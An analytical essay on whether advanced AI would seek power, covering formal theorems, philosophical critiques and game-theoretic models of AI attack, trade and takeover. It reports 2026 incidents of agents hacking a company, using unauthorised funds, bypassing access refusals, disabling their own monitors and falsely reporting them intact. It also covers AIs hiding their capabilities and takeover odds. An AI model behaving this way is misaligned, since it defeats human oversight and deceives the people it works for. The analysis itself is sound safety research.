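People worry about this result mainly because of shutdown. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, much like the left-hand room. Staying on keeps many other end states within reach, so it is the best choice under most rearrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. Death leads to one "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of long-run possibilities open, so avoiding the ghosts is usually best even for a player with no interest in points.

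### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks do not take place in such a world and that even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. Their result for patient agents concerns where such agents tend to end up and does not determine every step they take.

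"Most" here refers to a count of rearranged rewards in which every rearrangement has the same weight. It is not a forecast about the systems people will build, because developers do not choose rewards at random. The paper notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

An agent can also gain power in their sense without taking anything from anyone, as the robot does when it walks into the hall. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They did not prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They did prove that keeping options open is a good policy for most arbitrary goals, but this does not show that a capable AI would try to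 rule.

### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual argument covers that distance without defending it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that other writers tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
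- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom uses the word "implying" to get from Goal Realization (power would help agents achieve many different goals) to Goal Pursuit (agents would seek power). Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one of them. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to control the world. That is partly because they expect to fail, but Thorstad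 thinks most people would find controlling the world unappealing anyway. An argument for existential risk has to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree), and evidence that power is useful does not establish that.

The distinction is sound, but Thorstad requires a stronger claim than the danger depends on. Carlsmith's argument needs only *some* deployed systems to seek power on a large scale. If nine in ten capable agents had the scruples of an ordinary person, Thorstad's claim about a wide range of agents would be false, but the remaining agents could still be a serious problem.

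### How misaligned an AI would have to be

Thorstad argues that even if developers are likely to build misaligned systems, those systems would not necessarily disempower people, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned under the usual definitions. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or want something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed that loss.

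The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a hypothetical example of such a failure, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Real systems have made smaller mistakes of the same kind. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to seek the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

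Thorstad does not dispute these cases, but he notes that the agents were very simple. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects errors like those of the simple agents to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied situations.

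This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI would take an instruction absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about motives, because GPT-4o's answer shows only that it could say what a decent agent would say. Thorstad notes that a system that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plans, and such a system would have refused in much the same words.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad argues that the theorem cannot replace the argument from misalignment. An agent that resists shutdown has not necessarily tried to disempower anyone. Resistance would make an agent that already wanted to disempower people harder to stop, but the theorem doesn't show why it would want to. Power in Turner's sense is compatible with almost any purpose. An agent could seek the best position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

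Thorstad's most inventive objection concerns the counting. Suppose the left-hand room in the robot's world becomes a wing of ten rooms, which he calls Dreamland. The robot can move freely between these rooms but can never leave the wing, and all it does there is count sheep. There are now 13 rooms in total, and if their rewards are random, the chance that the best one is in Dreamland is 10 in 13 (about 77%). The argument that most robots would avoid a single shutdown state therefore also implies that most would now choose to count sheep for ever.

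If that conclusion is right, engineers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the ten rooms are really one room repeated ten times, we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states. A defender of the theorem might add that the world outside will always contain more possibilities than any Dreamland engineers could build, but that would not explain why a majority of states should predict a preference. Which outcomes count as different depends on what the agent cares about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without any assumptions about that.

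Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he ranks helping first. Of the 24 ways to arrange his ranking, 18 put a crime first, the same three in four as in the robot's world. But he did not have a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his ability to learn about right and wrong made those 18 very unlikely.

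This is a stronger objection than the Dreamland case because it means the count can't support any forecast. But it requires Thorstad to assume that training will do for an AI roughly what upbringing did for him. He says that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that it should shut down before it disempowered humanity. That conclusion may be easy to reach, but the training must also make the AI act on it.

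### Random desires and neat stories

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, has asked what an instrumentally rational AI with randomly chosen desires would do. He found some tendencies that such agents would share, and Thorstad reports that keeping options open may be one of them. Gallow doubts that this leads to power over people. Disempowering humanity could close options, for instance by leaving fewer other agents to interact with. An AI could also prefer to have options later without doing everything possible to keep them.

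Gallow also warns against defining "power" in a way that settles the argument. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more power is useful to everyone, but only because the definition excludes anything that could make it unattractive. Real attempts to gain power take time, use up goodwill and mean giving up other opportunities. Thorstad concludes that nobody can derive a dangerous motive from almost no assumptions about the agent. Anyone who predicts such a motive has to say something about how the system works and how it came to have its goals.

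In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He thinks they assume, without saying so, that an AI will pursue one narrow, coherent goal and choose every action for its consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motives and personas learned from their training text. Amodei adds that people who do not build AI systems badly underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong.

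Amodei objects to treating power-seeking as inevitable, but he thinks it could emerge by messier routes than the classic argument describes. He writes that the world is considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than it was in 2023.

Critics of the essay answered that the incentives exist whatever an AI's personality is like. They argued that competition, in markets as in biology, rewards whoever gains resources and removes rivals, so a system that never did this would lose to one that did. Others defended Amodei with the example of an AI programmer. It might understand that taking over the world would make its software slightly more likely to get finished, and still just write the software, because its training rewarded writing good code, not maximising the probability that the code would exist.

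The defenders better explain how today's systems came to behave as they do. The critics' point about competition is a reason to expect that somebody will eventually build a more ruthless agent, but it does not show that any particular capable agent will become ruthless on its own.

### Why near-absolute power is different

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers the best reply to these critics because he accepts much of what they say. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are unknown. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as gaining power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

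In the simplest case, one position offers everything that another offers and something more, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the richer position. If the richer position is better in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some small risk to reach it. Survival is roughly a case of this sort, because a living agent could usually do nothing and produce the same result as if it were dead, and it also has other choices.

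Real choices are seldom so clear. Most of them open some possibilities and close others, and then the usefulness of power may predict nothing. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, after which the other three are equally likely. The other position lets it pick an outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the rest, so that the favoured outcome has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Two agents would value these positions differently:

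| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one disaster (worth 0, everything else worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To win one prize (worth 1, everything else worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent prefers the position that offers more protection, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the one that offers a better chance of getting what it wants. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict both choices. Tarsney proves that, in general, no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents will tend to choose without more information about their goals.

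The difficulty disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that fears a disaster can prevent it, and an agent that wants a prize can have it, so both get an expected utility of 1. They no longer face a trade-off that they would make differently. No agent will ever have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

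Tarsney allows two exceptions. An agent may decline to seek total power if its prospects are already very good or if it would lose too much by trying. To see how these combine, suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt brings the worst. An agent whose present prospects are worth *v* then gains by trying only if its probability of success is greater than *v*. An agent with prospects worth 0.9 needs a better than 90% chance, while one with prospects worth 0.2, perhaps because its developers are about to replace its goals, needs only a better than 20% chance.

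How worrying this is depends on the world the AI will live in. In a world much like the present one, even the most powerful individuals cannot come close to absolute power. Pursuing power there is risky and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world we might be able to predict relatively little about how AI agents would behave from the fact that power is useful. But if a superhuman AI had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most of the goals it might have would make the opportunity tempting. So the further ahead a system could get, the less we need to know about its goals to expect it to want power.

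Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have random goals, and he leaves open whether alignment will be hard. An agent might also dislike seeking power, apart from its consequences. Thorstad's bank-robbery example is about this kind of aversion. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, but developers can try to ensure that an AI has the aversion, so this is a natural place for them to intervene.

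One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings for everybody. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, which is the situation people who worry about takeover have in mind.

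### What misbehaving agents seem to want

By 2026 the argument could draw on real incidents instead of imaginary robots. In July some of OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so, and OpenAI then set up a public page for reports of misbehaviour. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

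Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes six cases that OpenAI published in September, which included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. In one case, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment to complete its task. A model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

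On 20 October OpenAI described two further episodes in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search and took this as a reason to silence security alerts. The other removed a monitor while copying the design of a different program, then falsely told its user the monitor was still there. OpenAI said this might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, which seems to mean continuing a legitimate task when the agent should stop. It also said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

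An earlier case gives the idea some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, whose persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access to the model until it had new tests and better monitoring. The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI had trained the model to work for long periods without giving up, and that the model was just as persistent in trying to get past the limits of its test environment.

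An agent seeking power for later use should take more than its task needs, try to keep it, and do so across many kinds of work, while an agent trying only to finish its task should take what it needs and stop there. By that test, most of the published cases look like the removal of obstacles. The hospital data served the research, the payment served the task, and the two monitors were removed during routine programming. None of these agents appears to have stored up money or access for a larger plan.

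One of the September cases fits this argument less well. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) refers to an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". The agent may have wanted independence, or it may just have deleted an instruction it found inconvenient.

Behavior can still be harmful if it comes from removing obstacles rather than from instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot did not value power for its own sake either, and it resisted its owner because the owner's plans meant fewer games of chess. An agent that removes a monitor to finish a piece of code is doing something similar on a very small scale. If its task lasted for years and covered a large part of the economy, people's ability to interrupt it would be a permanent obstacle. Present agents seem to lack a goal that outlasts the task, so they have little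 reason to gather power for the future.

These agents may also have learned to cheat during training without reasoning about power at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded successful cheating. When a grader fails to detect cheating, the cheating is rewarded and becomes more likely. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag what the agent had done. If Bengio is right, the agents may have picked up a habit of getting past restrictions, which would fit Amodei's picture of messy, half-accidental motives better than that of a single-minded maximiser. Better grading could then prevent much of the cheating.

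The agents' written reasoning seems to weaken Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will keep a capable system in check. The earlier evidence for that hope was a refusal from GPT-4o. The agent that took the hospital data asked itself several times whether its actions were "ethical" and then carried on. The agent that spent the cryptocurrency wondered whether it had permission, reasoned that anybody could have stolen the money, and later decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both recognised a moral question but acted anyway. These were small wrongs, though, and people who commit minor fraud do not usually go on to overthrow governments, so Thorstad's distinction between seeking some advantage and seeking a catastrophic one survives.

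The cases cannot show how common this behaviour is, because OpenAI published misbehaviour it had found and did not say how many tasks went well. They also cannot rule out a motive that an agent has good reason to hide. In an earlier account of how it monitors its coding agents, OpenAI reported no evidence of motives beyond the original task, such as self-preservation, but it relied on another of its models to do the monitoring.

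None of these agents had any prospect of near-absolute power either, so their failure to pursue larger ambitions is weak evidence of how a much stronger system would respond to the temptation Tarsney describes. ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models have a general tendency to evade monitoring. The most informative tests would give an agent a task that monitoring does not hinder, because an agent that still disabled the monitor could not be doing so to finish the task.

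## When an agent would gain more by cooperating than by fighting

Tarsney's agent weighs a risky bid for near-absolute power against the prospects it already has. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) made a similar comparison for an AI deciding whether to attack people or work with them. He thought Omohundro's drives were less threatening in an AI that might lose such a conflict than in one sure of winning. The weaker AI is less likely to succeed, so it also has less motive to try.

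### The odds at which fighting pays

Let W be the value an AI places on winning a conflict, L the value of losing it, and C the value of cooperating instead. If its chance of success is p, fighting has an expected value of pW + (1 − p)L. That is greater than C only if

p > (C − L)/(W − L)

Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are only illustrative.

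| Value of cooperating | Fighting pays only if the chance of success is above | What kind of agent this might be |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | One that does fairly well under the present arrangement but could use much more |
| 95 | 95% | One with modest wants, which people can satisfy almost completely |
| 10 | 10% | One whose ambitions dwarf anything people can offer |

Shulman suggested that if nobody can build reliably safe AI, developers might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands would take few resources to satisfy. People could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI would get from cooperating and from a successful attack.

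Making failure worse also helps deter rebellion, up to a point. If losing is worth −100 and cooperating is worth 60, the threshold rises from 60% to 80%. But if an AI expects its owners to delete it whatever it does, C equals L, and any chance of success is enough reason to rebel.

An AI with very large ambitions is nearly as hard to deter. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their quantity, and people can offer it a thousandth of what it could take by conquest. It would then fight if its chance of winning were better than one in a thousand. The comparison is therefore reassuring only about AIs that would get much of what they want from peace.

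It also covers only one moment. An AI planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would value cooperating now partly for the chance to attack later.

### Trading and taking

Some writers have gone further than Shulman and treated cooperation as an instrumental goal. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser argued that powerful AIs would behave ethically because trade is useful to almost everyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) to find out when this would be true.

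Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step an agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up these values, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

Now suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. If it can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan involves extracting some. This still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

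In the paper's toy example, each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, the agent burns all the digits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. Regions it does care about aren't safe either, because the agent rearranges them to suit itself.

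An agent like this will trade with people only as long as trade brings in more resources than force or any other method. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser could be right about a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they think he would be wrong about one with a decisive strategic advantage. They also think the far greater supply of energy in space is not enough reason to expect the agent to leave the Earth alone, since it could take both. Someone who expects that has to argue that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources.

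The paper acknowledges that its theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The most important factor is how much the agent loses by taking resources, and the model doesn't explain what determines that. It doesn't explicitly represent other agents who plan, form alliances and retaliate. It assumes the agent can predict what its actions will achieve, whoever lives in the region. The model gives good reason to think that an unopposed maximiser would take resources, but Shulman asked about an AI that faces opposition.

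### Four reasons for a stronger AI to hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, tries to show that even a much stronger AI might restrain itself. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. He works through four cases, each with less protection for people than the one before.

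In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. It would most like to steal the zinc without being punished, but it would rather pay the market price than steal and be fined or lose its electricity. It will therefore trade if it believes the threat of punishment. People will carry out that threat only if tolerating the theft would leave them worse off than punishing it, so they may tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

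In the second case the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and they never return. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that they stay. Let S be its gain from taking everything once, s its gain in each later period after people have left, and T its gain in each period from skimming. Its discount factor δ measures its patience, as γ did in Turner's formula. Skimming is the better policy if

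δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, skimming forever is worth at least as much to the AI as taking everything if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 to it, compared with 190 for taking everything.

This case depends on rivals that cannot rob one another and do not collude, and on people being able to move their productive capacity out of reach. In the third case, one AI dominates or several act together, and nobody can leave. The same formula still applies, because people who have lost everything will produce much less in future. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the output of the ruled. A dominant AI would therefore tax people regularly and leave them enough to go on working.

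He expects such an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some AI safety researchers hope to make AIs less inclined to seek power by training them to care only about the near future, but he warns that a dominant AI trained this way would have less reason to spare the people it lived off. He also accepts that his argument applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed, educate and provide medical care for its slaves if this raised their output.

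In the fourth case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson's answer comes from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so an AI that wants more zinc must pay for it in advance. If the zinc is worth 50 on delivery and the AI could get 40 by ignoring people and going elsewhere, it will pay as long as it values later gains at least 80% as much as immediate ones.

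Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. However, his cases assume that the AI wants what people produce more than the land and energy they use to produce it. Suppose that in the third case it could replace people with robots that brought it 50 in each later period. Putting 50 in place of s raises the required discount factor, δ, to 60/50, or 1.2. Since δ cannot exceed 1, even a perfectly patient AI would replace them.

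He does consider a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human output, and suggests that people could pay it to limit any damage it caused. But people would need to offer something it wanted and could not get more easily by taking it.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great damage but might lose an all-out conflict. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to delete or retrain one with the wrong goals. The AI has good reason to resist, and governments would side with the owner. The authors, a legal scholar and a philosopher, represent the situation with these payoffs:

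| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst.

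Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. Such a right would improve the AI's position only at human expense, so the AI would doubt that people would honour it. It also works only for some payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, any concession large enough to keep the AI obedient would be too large for people to want to make.

They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which people gave an AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than from a surprise attack. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines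 and other penalties begin to deter it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues for letting AIs hold assets through legal entities, because the better an AI does within the law, the less it stands to gain by going rogue. Those assets could also finance a treacherous turn, but the paper argues that AIs with bad goals would seek resources anyway, by less visible means, and that courts can confiscate what the legal entities own.

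The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but with enough of it, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less today than the one before it, an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. This need not defeat the proposal, because trades between people and AIs might happen so quickly that the discount between them is tiny. A bigger problem is the assumption that a surprise attack stays worth 5,000 even as trade makes the world richer and perhaps the AI stronger.

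Rights also do not remove the danger of mutual attack. A side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If a long peace is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more likely than not to trade too. If peace is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Trade makes trust more valuable and reduces how much of it each side needs, but each side still needs some trust before it will choose to trade.

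Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about human societies, but it may not apply to an AI that could replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

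### A partner that no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AIs might not need anything from people. They also say their proposal would fail if human labour lost all its value to AIs, but they expect this to take longer than many people think, mainly because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 an hour designing machines and could do a person's whole day of warehouse work in six minutes. Those six minutes would cost it 100 in lost design work, so it gains by paying a person 50 to do the job.

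That calculation assumes the AI's time is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for six minutes at a cost of 5, it would not pay a person 50. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs, but he makes an exception for a world in which energy can easily be turned into computing power. Starving people to run more AI might then be profitable.

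Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives the most complete reply to the hope that trade will protect people. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only because it needs their help. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, it will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because their help is worth no more than that.

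Whether this is enough depends on how many resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth as much. Exchange can then protect them only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them, that is, while θ is below 0.9. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall ability, because doubling that ability doubles what the AI can produce both with people's help and alone. A highly capable AI that depends on human technicians may therefore be a safer partner than a less capable one that doesn't.

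Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add some value, while Mohseni's condition requires them to add more than they need to receive. Even then, they may be paid less than their help is worth, because workers who can replace one another will bid down wages.

People can also protect themselves by making conflict more damaging for the AI. Mohseni adds this damage to the value of people's help, and the sum must exceed the share people need. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI produces more. For example, damage of 20 is a fifth of an output of 100 but only a fiftieth of an output of 1,000.

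Mohseni compares people with the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, even though nobody needed to bear them malice. He allows that an AI could leave people no worse off if it could get everything it wanted without affecting what they have. An AI with insatiable goals would eventually need to be almost perfectly aligned to keep providing for people, but one with limited goals would not. He assumes, but does not show, that AIs will become less dependent on people as they grow more capable. If new tasks for people kept appearing, trade could keep protecting them.

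### Promises between unequal parties

People might try to secure good terms while they still have something to offer. But a party whose power is growing cannot easily promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, a problem familiar from the study of war. The declining party may therefore prefer to act while it still can. Salib and Goldstein mention the Peloponnesian War and the First World War as arguable examples. They think trade avoids the problem because both sides gain from it, but that holds only if both expect to keep gaining.

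In Mohseni's version, people can stop AI development after an initial period of cooperation. They will stop if they expect to be worse off later, even if a binding promise from the AI would have made continuing better for both sides. An AI that knows this has reason to hide how capable it is, and even a well-meaning AI might do so to keep development going. Tests of its abilities could therefore mislead people when they most need accurate results. He recommends creating binding commitments early, before the AI can dictate the terms.

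*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI that can make convincing commitments could also make convincing threats, which would help it extort concessions. A law that restrains a very powerful AI also needs someone to enforce it. If people are too weak to do so, the remaining options are another AI, whose attitude to people would then matter, or some restraint built into the first AI.

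*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that fair legal procedures for restricting dangerous AIs might persuade AIs to accept the system. It acknowledges that people would have to pay for those procedures and AIs would have to accept limits on their freedom. Both might agree while they were roughly equal in power, but an AI that no longer feared people would need some other reason to keep to the agreement.

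### Several AIs preparing at once

The rival AIs in Thompson's second case restrain one another because people can choose which of them to live under. Without that choice, competition may favor AIs that leave people less. Mohseni considers AIs that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. One that leaves a tenth of its resources to people will spread more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless the second can expect to lose at least a tenth through detection and punishment. If AIs do the monitoring, detection becomes less likely as more of the monitors are misaligned.

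Rivals can also make one another hasty. Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI may act at poor odds if waiting would give another AI time to move first. Shulman illustrates how large this effect can be with a comparison. Suppose an AI values peace at 60, winning at 100 and losing at 0. Its chance of winning is 10% if it attacks now and 50% if it waits a year. With no rivals, the expected value is 60 for peace, 50 for attacking later and 10 for attacking now, so the AI keeps the peace.

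Now suppose there is a 90% chance that another AI will seize control within the year and leave the first AI with nothing. Peace is then worth only 6 and a later attack only 5, while an immediate attack is still worth 10. The first AI now attacks, even though its goals are the same and its odds are just as poor. In this example, attacking is the best choice only if the rival's chance of success is above five in six, so Sotala's argument holds only if AIs are very afraid of one another. Fear of rivals could also lead them to arm, as Turchin and Denkenberger expect.

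*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs inalienable property rights over their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the computers they need, partly to protect them from one another. If AIs trusted this protection, peace would be worth more to them and they would have less reason to strike first. But the protection would have to work even against the strongest AI, because the others would have most reason to fear it.

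An early attack could do lasting damage even if it failed. Sotala warns that a catastrophe short of extinction could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to plan and cooperate. The next AI to escape control might then have better odds against a less organised defence.

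## Whether one AI could get far enough ahead to act alone

An AI that would attack only if it were likely to win would need to be well ahead of everyone who might stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether any project gets that far ahead depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. If one project begins its takeoff three months before the next and takeoff lasts a week, the first project will have had a superintelligence for about twelve weeks before the second even starts. If takeoff instead lasts five years at a steady pace, the first project's lead is never more than a twentieth of the way to superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, while a slow one would probably leave several projects competing.

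The argument could also hold for a takeoff longer than a week. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies it to today's companies. She writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean far more progress. She thinks there is a good chance that whichever company is ahead when AI matches people at AI research will soon have vastly more powerful systems than any competitor. That company might then be too strong for its own government, especially if the armed forces had come to depend on its AI. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what the company wanted.

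### The arithmetic of a three-month lead

METR's best-known measurements give a rough idea of the numbers. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *d* months and a follower is *t* months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

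2^(*t*/*d*)

For a three-month lead at today's pace, that is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months (the pace in November 2026) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 months (twice as fast) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.36 months (ten times as fast) | about 320 times | about 100,000 times |

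Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. If the follower had such a model and the leader's model had a time horizon 320 times as long, the leader's could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

An AI that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily have more military power. METR's figures mostly cover software tasks whose answers a computer can check, while an army also needs materials, factories and time to build things. A huge advantage in research might decide a contest that depended only on research, but nobody knows how much of that advantage would carry over to a war.

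The measurements are also less exact than the table suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its set of tasks in January. METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 longest tasks in that set and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is more than the effect of a three-month lead at today's pace, although such an error would probably affect rival models similarly.

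### A winner in a slow takeoff

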